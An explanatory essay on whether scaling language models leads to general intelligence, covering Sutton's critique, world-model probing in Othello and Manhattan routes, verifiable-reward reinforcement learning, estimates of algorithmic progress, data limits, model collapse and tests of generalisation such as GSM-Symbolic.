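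An undated forum post, *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, suggests a mechanism behind the same worry. To lower its loss, a model trained to predict the next move in every recorded game of chess would have to learn amateurs' blunders as well as grandmasters' best moves, and even which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. The records take up several gigabytes, while Stockfish, which plays far better than any person, fits in 3 or 4 megabytes. By this rough comparison, less than a thousandth of the information in the records is about winning. The post predicts that newer models trained by text prediction will barely improve at unfamiliar games as complex as chess, even as their loss and ordinary test scores improve. Test results could clearly disprove this prediction, unlike the octopus argument.

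The chess example also suggests a way around the problem. A model that can predict strong players has learned something about strong play. The post concedes that asking the model to imitate Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, can bring this out, and further training might do so more thoroughly. The post objects that later training can work only with abstractions the model already has, and that a weak judge cannot teach a better student. A commenter replies that finding the flaw in a proof is much easier than writing a correct one, so a smaller model that rejects bad answers could still improve a larger one. The post's author largely agrees when the judge has to check something specific and objective.

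### A predictor without a goal

Richard Sutton objects that text prediction has no consequences. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that next-token prediction was a language model's goal. Sutton replied that it can't be a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. He also said that in normal use the model gets no feedback on whether its reply was right. An infant waves its arms, finds out what happens and adjusts. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, which Sutton thinks is very different from learning what will happen next.

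Patel replied that a model will predict a user's response if asked, and that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its approach is failing and start again. This did not persuade Sutton, who counts something as a prediction only if the system changes when it turns out wrong. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he complained that a model's weights (its parameters) never change while people are using it. Javed, his former student, mentioned exceptions, including Cursor's code-completion model, which the company updates from its users' behaviour. Sutton also called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" but estimated, without giving a basis, that using language makes up 20 to 25 percent of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build an alternative to language models.

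Sutton is right that pretraining never rewards a model for changing anything in the world, but he separates what people say too sharply from what happens. The next words in a laboratory report may be a measurement, and in a trial record they may be the verdict. A model that predicts those words well has predicted an event. But it can only do this for events that somebody wrote down, and it could not choose the experiment.

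Patel also asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but objected that in each case behind "The Bitter Lesson", people who started from human knowledge became attached to it and lost to people who did not. He was generalising from a handful of cases, and he said he was speculating about the reason.

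### What accurate prediction can require

The usual reply to all these critics is that predicting text well can require a model to represent what the text describes. For example, a model might have to complete the sentence "Maria put seven marbles in an empty bag, took out three and put one back, so the bag now holds". To give "five" a high probability, it must either keep track of the marbles or have memorised a nearly identical sentence. There are too many combinations of names, objects and numbers to memorise them all, so at some point counting becomes easier. Patel made this argument to Sutton, saying that to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text, a system would have to build a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change.

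Board games are a convenient way to test whether training produces such a representation, because researchers know the exact state of the board at every moment. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. They trained a small GPT-style model to continue lists of moves such as "E3" and "D6", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 140,000 tournament games.

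On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on tournament games and 93.29% for an untrained model. To test whether the model had just memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the model again. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

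Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a small separate program trained to read a feature from the network's internal values. The best probe misread whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also edited the internal values until the probe's reading changed for one square, and checked whether the predicted moves fitted the edited board. The model's list of legal moves then had an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for positions that cannot arise in a legal game. This is strong evidence that the model used something like a board to predict moves.

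Later work strengthened the result. The 2022 probe was fairly complex, so it was unclear how much of the board layout the probe was computing itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that a linear probe, which can only add up weighted values, could read the layout from the same network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

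### Directions through Manhattan

A model's representation might still work in familiar situations but fail when somebody intervenes. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, draws on a standard result about causation, that observational data alone do not generally determine what an intervention will do. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Human text includes many reports of people intervening, so it isn't purely observational, but a model's training data may still contain too few of them.

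In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of failure using taxi rides in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. They trained some models on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks through the city.

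Nearly every next turn the models predicted was legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, so by the usual tests it had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next steps are weak evidence. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picks columns at random would almost always make a legal move without any information about the board. So they tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map they drew from the second model's directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Adding random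 errors to correct directions at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain the result.

They also forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing a chosen turn with another legal one. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
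| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Both models had the same objective, predicting the next direction, so the objective alone cannot explain why one broke down and the other mostly did not. The random-walk model was larger and had more data, but size was not the whole reason, because an equally large model trained on the slightly altered shortest routes also broke down. Random walks include every kind of wrong turn and show what can follow each one. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where the model trained on random games handled detours almost perfectly and the one trained on tournament games failed immediately. Human writing is arguably closer to the tournament games, since writers mostly describe people doing sensible things.

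Full-sized language models showed a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle from Vafa and colleagues in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave conflicting answers about what could come next.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Newer tests use planets instead of streets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The software found a different, meaningless formula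 for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was a cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The same study found that Othello models often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. This supports the critics, because the models had to predict legal moves and learned as much of the board as that task required.

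Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that some of the failure with planets came from design choices. The original model treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. The researchers instead gave a model ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make it more stable. When the model could use 100 past positions, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When it could use only the last two, its internal values matched the Newtonian force almost perfectly. So text-style prediction does not rule out learning the deeper law. But the ellipse-fitting model predicted more accurately, so a developer choosing between the two by loss would have rejected the Newtonian one.

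These are small models, each trained on a single subject, whereas a large language model is also trained on physics textbooks that state Newton's law. The experiments still show that the third premise holds in some cases and not in others. Depending on the data and the design, prediction can produce either a working model of the world or a patchwork that only looks like one, and a good prediction score isn't enough to tell which.

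### How checkable answers change the target

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the second premise's target. Suppose the problem is to find the largest solution of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 = 0, an example from Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. The solutions are −12, 2 and 5. In one common version of the method, training goes like this:

1. The developer stores the problem, the answer 5 and a program that compares answers. Nobody has to supply a worked solution.
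2. The model writes several attempts, say eight, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. One attempt tries small whole numbers and finds that 2 works. It divides the cubic by x − 2 to get x² + 7x − 60, factors that into (x + 12)(x − 5) and answers 5. Another attempt stops at the first solution it finds and answers 2.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in 5 and 0 to the rest. If three of the eight are right, the average is 0.375.
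4. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average. The correct ones are 0.625 above it and the wrong ones 0.375 below, so the algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely.
5. The process repeats over a large number of problems. Habits that often lead to right answers, such as looking for further solutions after finding one, become more common.

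In symbols, training now tries to raise

$$J = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

where x is the problem, y is a possible attempt, p is the probability that the model writes it and r is its reward. For the cubic, J is simply the model's chance of answering 5. A perfect imitation of a textbook that ends in 2 earns nothing.

This stage therefore gives the model something close to a goal in Sutton's sense. Patel pointed out to him that such models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said that mathematics differs from the physical world because its rules determine what each step leads to, whereas in the world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. This concession narrows his objection from language models in general to subjects where nobody can compute the result of an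 action.

This method still needs text prediction, though no longer as the final target. If all eight attempts fail, each one's score equals the average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The model must already succeed sometimes, and pretraining makes that likely. Patel made this point in reply to Sutton, arguing that human text gives the model a reasonable starting point and experience can improve on it.

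The new target also leaves a lot out. The reward in the example depends only on the final number, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. Many valuable results also have no reliable checker. A program can confirm that the answer is 5, but it cannot easily confirm that an explanation is clear, that a question is worth asking, or that a student who answered 2 would learn more from a hint than from the solution. Developers can have people or other models rate such things, but then they are training the model to win approval. Marcus made a similar point in February 2025. He observed that companies were all demonstrating their reasoning models on mathematics and code, where they could generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that the method would work well in open-ended situations.

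### Right answers without insight

Accuracy can be the wrong thing to measure even when a perfect checker exists. Achille and Soatto note that a program can solve any problem that has a checker by listing every possible answer and testing each one. For the cubic, it could try every whole number from −120 to 120 and keep the largest that works, which would give the right answer without any algebra. They argue that learning makes a solver for this kind of task faster rather than more accurate.

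They build on an old result about a universal solver, a single program that can tackle any such task:

$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)} \, T_A(x)$$

T_A and T_U are the times that the best specialised program, A, and the universal solver need for problem x, and ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. If A is 100 bits long, the universal solver may take about 10³⁰ times longer than A, which makes it useless in practice. Experience reduces this time. Achille and Soatto show that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Thirty shared bits could make the search about a billion times faster.

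A graph of accuracy against model size doesn't show how much time the models take. Accuracy can rise because larger models have more insight or because they can do more searching, and the graph looks the same in both cases. Achille and Soatto call the extreme case of searching a savant, a system that solves everything by exhaustive computation and has learned nothing it could use elsewhere. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or compute instead.

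The proof applies to the limiting case of unlimited resources, so it doesn't show that any existing model works this way. Every real developer has limited resources, and the same theory implies that learning helps under those conditions. Achille and Soatto also acknowledge that most real problems lack a perfect checker. Their argument does establish that a high score means little until we know how much computation went into each answer.

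### Marcus's forecasts

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, the same month that Chinchilla beat the forecasters' expectations. The title was wrong about the near future. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly mocked it, though he too now argues that language models will not be enough. The article argued more carefully that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's Law of computer chips arguably had. The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss curve looks more like a long pause than a wall, since it ended with GPT-5.3.

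Marcus's longer-standing prediction is that scaling alone would never produce general intelligence. In the late 2025 essay he declared it confirmed, citing the change of mood among researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He was right that developers would need more than bigger models and more text, since they turned to reinforcement learning and inference compute. But the weak scaling claim implies this too, and fewer people held the pure version than he suggests. In his 2025 Fortune article, he quotes Nando de Freitas's "The Game is Over" as an example but stops before de Freitas calls for better memory and new kinds of data. Marcus also recommended building systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Developers mostly kept the same kind of network and trained it differently, although the programs that check a model's proofs are a small step toward what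 he recommended.

In February 2025 Marcus predicted that inference compute would help for a while on some problems but would probably not rescue generative AI. He underestimated how far it would go in mathematics. Within months models reached the Olympiad gold-medal standard, and they have since solved open problems. That success doesn't settle his doubts about open-ended work, because he would expect a method that relies on checkers to succeed in mathematics. The evidence better supports his doubts about Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. The systems of that time failed Aguilera Briones's tests of breadth and of learning new skills. Marcus also told readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon" in the AI market, but he gave no date or size, so this prediction can hardly count for or against him.

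On reliability, he pointed out that Grok 3, a model from Musk's company xAI, had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still gave him a report of a Montana earthquake that had not happened and failed to label the parts of a bicycle. These examples show that more compute had not eliminated such errors by early 2025. Finding out whether the errors were becoming rarer would require testing both models on the same questions.

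## How much of recent progress came from larger models and more data?

Giving Grok 2 and Grok 3 the same questions would show how much better the newer model is, but not why. A new model usually differs from the one before it in several ways. It may have more parameters and more training text. Its developer may also have found a better training method, chosen the text more carefully, added reinforcement learning or let the model reason for longer before it answers. The strong scaling claim concerns only the number of parameters and the amount of text. By several recent estimates, better methods account for more than half of progress, but these estimates are rough, and the categories overlap too much for an exact split.

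### How researchers separate methods from compute

Researchers usually express every improvement as an amount of compute saved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a curve of capability against training compute for one way of building models. A better method reaches the same capability with less compute, which shifts the curve to the left. The size of the shift is called the compute efficiency gain, so a method that needs a third of the compute has a threefold gain.

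People often call these gains "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. Choosing better text therefore counts as algorithmic progress, while adding more text counts as compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how an AI company could do the calculation. The company trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It calculates from its 2025 scaling curve that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. The improvement is therefore equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. A factor of 3 came from using more compute, and a factor of about 3.3 came from better methods.

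Outsiders rarely have such curves, so they work from public test results. These are hard to compare over several years, because an old model scores near zero on a new test and a new model scores near 100% on an old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and tests on a single scale:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

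C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of test b, and α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

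Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The fit placed GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.09 and an α of 5, they would score about 17%, 50% and 94%. Using this common scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year, a figure that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report.

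The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. A company that trains its models hard for the tests in the collection will also appear to have found a more efficient way to train them.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, the share of progress due to methods is log a / (log a + log c). The table shows this share for three published estimates of a, with c fixed at 4.

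| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share due to better methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older estimate, data from 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 56% |
| MIRI, models from 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 67% to 75% |

The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It uses a slightly different measure, the fall in the compute needed to match a level of performance that other models have already reached. Matching a level may well be easier than reaching it first, so this estimate is probably too high for the frontier. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share due to algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80%.

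### Anthropic's figures

In the December 2026 post that published Anthropic's loss curve, Jared Kaplan also disclosed how much compute the company's models had needed. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That limit is about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020, and less than twice what it would take to train the imaginary model in the earlier table, which has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text.

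Kaplan attributes the growth of capability in recent years mainly to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

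The 10²⁶ figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. But it applies only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov comments there that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The figure may also not be typical of other companies. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it does not know their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

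McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. If their estimates are too high mainly for recent models, studies that rely on those estimates understate how much methods have improved.

The disclosure does not look self-serving, because Anthropic is asking for rules that would cover more of its own models. Some American laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic wants a threshold of 10²⁵. But the public cannot check Kaplan's wider claim about what drove progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

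### Why there is no exact split

Many improvements in method bring larger gains when a developer has more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model and replaced one component at a time with an older version, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9.

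Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM that it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Extending this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a gain of several hundredfold. The gain from replacing the 2020 scaling law with Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text also grows with compute. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

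A developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 but never added computing power would have gained far less from it. The additional gain that came with more compute is hard to divide between the transformer and the compute, just as it is hard to say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the exact shares depend on a long extrapolation. Davidson thinks separating the effects of methods and compute is less of a problem for AI companies, which probably compare new methods with old ones every few months, before compute has grown much.

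Developers also need compute to find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times R^{0.45}$$

where L is research labour, by people or by AI, and R is the compute available for experiments. Doubling the labour alone raises the rate by 46%, doubling the compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more computers for experiments as its researchers became more productive, and counting that compute separately reduces AI's share to under half. None of it shows up in the operation count of the final training run, so the 10²⁶ figure leaves out much of what a Claude model really cost in compute.

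### Does this count against the strong scaling claim?

If Kaplan is right, progress over the last few years doesn't fit the strong claim that no new ideas are needed. It also fits the weak claim poorly, since Kaplan ranks better algorithms ahead of larger training runs as a source of progress.

A defender of scaling can reply that better algorithms matter because they achieve more with the same compute. By definition, a sixfold efficiency gain means that the old method would have reached the same capability with six times the compute. On this view, new methods produced results sooner and with less compute, but scale alone would have produced them eventually.

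That is reasonable for small gains, because a company can check a factor of two or three by training another model. The numbers become less realistic over several years, since three years of sixfold gains amount to a factor of 216. To match that with compute alone, at Chinchilla's ratio, a developer would need about 15 times as many parameters and 15 times as much text. Nobody has trained 2023-style models at that scale, so their performance there is an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on such extrapolations for older designs, because the LSTM fell further behind as the training runs grew.

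Their results support a more modest version of the reply. The methods that contributed most made good use of more compute, as Sutton recommended in "The Bitter Lesson". The evidence fits the weak claim that methods and compute multiply each other's effects. It can't refute the strong claim about the future, since today's methods may be the last that are needed, but the record so far gives little reason to expect that.

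### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of progress that did not come from a larger pretrained model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of about 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on a capability index, according to 机器之心. The larger gain came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without long written reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. If those models show how much scores would have risen without reasoning, then reasoning accounts for more than half of the increase. That probably overstates its share, because companies put most of their effort into reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence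 that progress sped up on three of four measures and also attributed this to reasoning models.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) argues that the rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to its use of AI to write code, but nostalgebraist suggests that the company may just have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The public scores fit both explanations.

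Reasoning models use more compute for reinforcement learning, which the developer pays for once, and for inference, which someone pays for each time the model answers. In October 2025, Toby Ord compared the returns to the two, using graphs that OpenAI and other companies had published. On tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, a hundredfold increase in inference compute typically raised the score from about 20% to 80%. With that increase, a model that wrote 1,000 tokens per problem would write about 100,000.

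Scaling up reinforcement learning improved scores much less. A hundredfold increase raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Ord attributes this to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining it is corrected on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

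Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because companies had spent so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A chart xAI published suggested that its spending on the two was already about equal for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap growth in reinforcement learning was nearly over and that further gains would depend more on inference, which costs money every time a model is used.

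Overall progress did not slow in the following year. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 149 on Anthropic's index, and Claude Fable 5.2, from the second half of 2026, scores 179.4. This is consistent with Ord's arithmetic, because reinforcement learning was not the only thing that improved. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining was contributing again, though the faster fall could have come from bigger models, better text or better methods.

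The cost of inference is also falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite one study that found the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and another that found an average factor of 13. At the first rate, a result that costs $100 today would cost $1 in two to three years.

Reinforcement learning may also be more predictable than Ord's few graphs could show. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time for the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Scores followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, and the early part of a run could predict the later part. Some choices of method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. This partly answers Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that reinforcement learning has no public scaling law, but the curve predicts scores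 only on problems like those in training, not how far the skill will carry over to other work.

### How much text is left?

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. They revised this in 2024, after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages work well and that a model can train on the same text several times. They now estimated that the stock of usable public text was about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

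The limited supply of text has not stopped progress so far, and Anthropic's compute figures help to explain why. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. Text needs grow with the square root of compute, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would need about 180 trillion. Many developers use more tokens per parameter, which brings the limit closer. Better methods have therefore postponed the shortage as well as saving money. The shortage still matters to the strong claim, which relies on more text as well as larger models.

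Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the limit fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate by acting in simulations or in the real world. Synthetic data works best when something outside the model can check it. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a new mathematics problem and a program finds that 5 are correct. Training on those 5 gives the model information it did not reliably have before, because the program picked them out. A model can also restate a scarce document in many ways, which makes the document's content easier to learn in training.

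Model-generated text cannot supply facts that are missing from both the model and its sources. A model whose training data never mentioned a particular village can generate a thousand pages about it, but training the next model on those pages will not give it any true information about the village.

Unchecked synthetic text can also make models worse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains some rare fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it. Over many generations, rare material disappears and errors build up, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training each version of a small language model on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded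 to a passage about medieval architecture with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

That experiment replaced most or all of the original text with each generation of models, which a sensible developer would not do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's text to it, and the models did not collapse. The risk of collapse is greatest in subjects where little human text exists and nobody checks what the models add.

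Much of the new data is also narrower than the web text it supplements. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that the first language models became general by training on the public web, but progress got harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To improve a model at a particular programming language or a specialised area of finance, researchers may now have to find or generate text about it, remove duplicates and poor material, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated websites for it to practise on. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, according to 机器之心.

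This is a bigger problem for the strong claim than better algorithms are. A more efficient algorithm improves a model at almost everything, so it can substitute for extra compute. A simulated booking site mainly teaches the model to use booking sites, and someone had to decide that skill was worth teaching. Ng expects rapid progress to continue in this piecemeal way, helped by models' limited ability to generalise.

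## Can models reason about problems unlike those they were trained on?

If models could work out unfamiliar tasks from what they already know, developers would not have to build a practice website for each new skill. Success on problems unlike those in training is called generalisation, and the strong scaling claim holds only if models can do a great deal of it. In 2024 and 2025 researchers published several simple tests that leading models failed badly. The leading models of late 2026 score almost perfectly on the best known of them, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from size, training methods or the software around the model.

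### Leaked questions and misleading formats

Testing generalisation requires problems that were not in the model's training data. Nobody outside the company that built the model can guarantee that a problem is new, because developers rarely publish the trillions of tokens used to train leading models. People post test questions and solutions on the web, and the next model trains on those pages. This contamination raises scores without improving ability.

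Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model has trained on test material. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a family of puzzle tests, gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think some of its puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the test or mentioning colours. In its written reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the puzzles' colour code does. ARC Prize (2025) took this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of its material. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar sign in AIME, the American high-school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, possibly because they had trained on the 2024 problems.

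ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private to help test whether models can solve problems they weren't trained on. But if both sets follow the same pattern, training on many public puzzles may also prepare a model for the private ones.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. If the model runs out of room for its answer, or the testing software deletes its notes, a low score may have little to do with its reasoning. Both problems have affected well-known tests.

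Problems can differ from a model's training data to varying degrees. A school problem with new numbers is close to that data, a longer version of a known puzzle is further away, and a game with unstated rules is further still.

### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested how well models solve school mathematics problems when only the names and numbers change. The problems came from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 that need only the four basic operations. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, all with the same solution steps as the originals. They tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

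Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the names lowered scores only a little, while changing the numbers lowered them more. The drop varied by model and was negligible for GPT-4o.

Scores also varied between sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce it. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question independently, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores are typically about 18 points apart.

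Adding conditions to a problem had a clearer effect. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill above $10, so the call costs $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and by more each time. If the chance of error were the same at every step and each condition added one step, the drops would get slightly smaller, but a condition can add more than one step.

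Scores fell most when a problem included a clause that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this cut the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by more than 65%, and o1-preview's score also fell significantly.

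Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem, none of which had the useless clause. These made the intended method plain, but the strongest models they tried this on still did no better. Oddly, a few weaker models improved a lot. The strongest models' results make it harder to blame their errors on misjudging the question rather than the arithmetic. That explanation is otherwise plausible, because school problems seldom include an unneeded number, and a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis matter.

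Larger models seem to have been less sensitive to new numbers, but they still made the kiwi mistake. Two of the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, also made it despite being trained with reinforcement learning.

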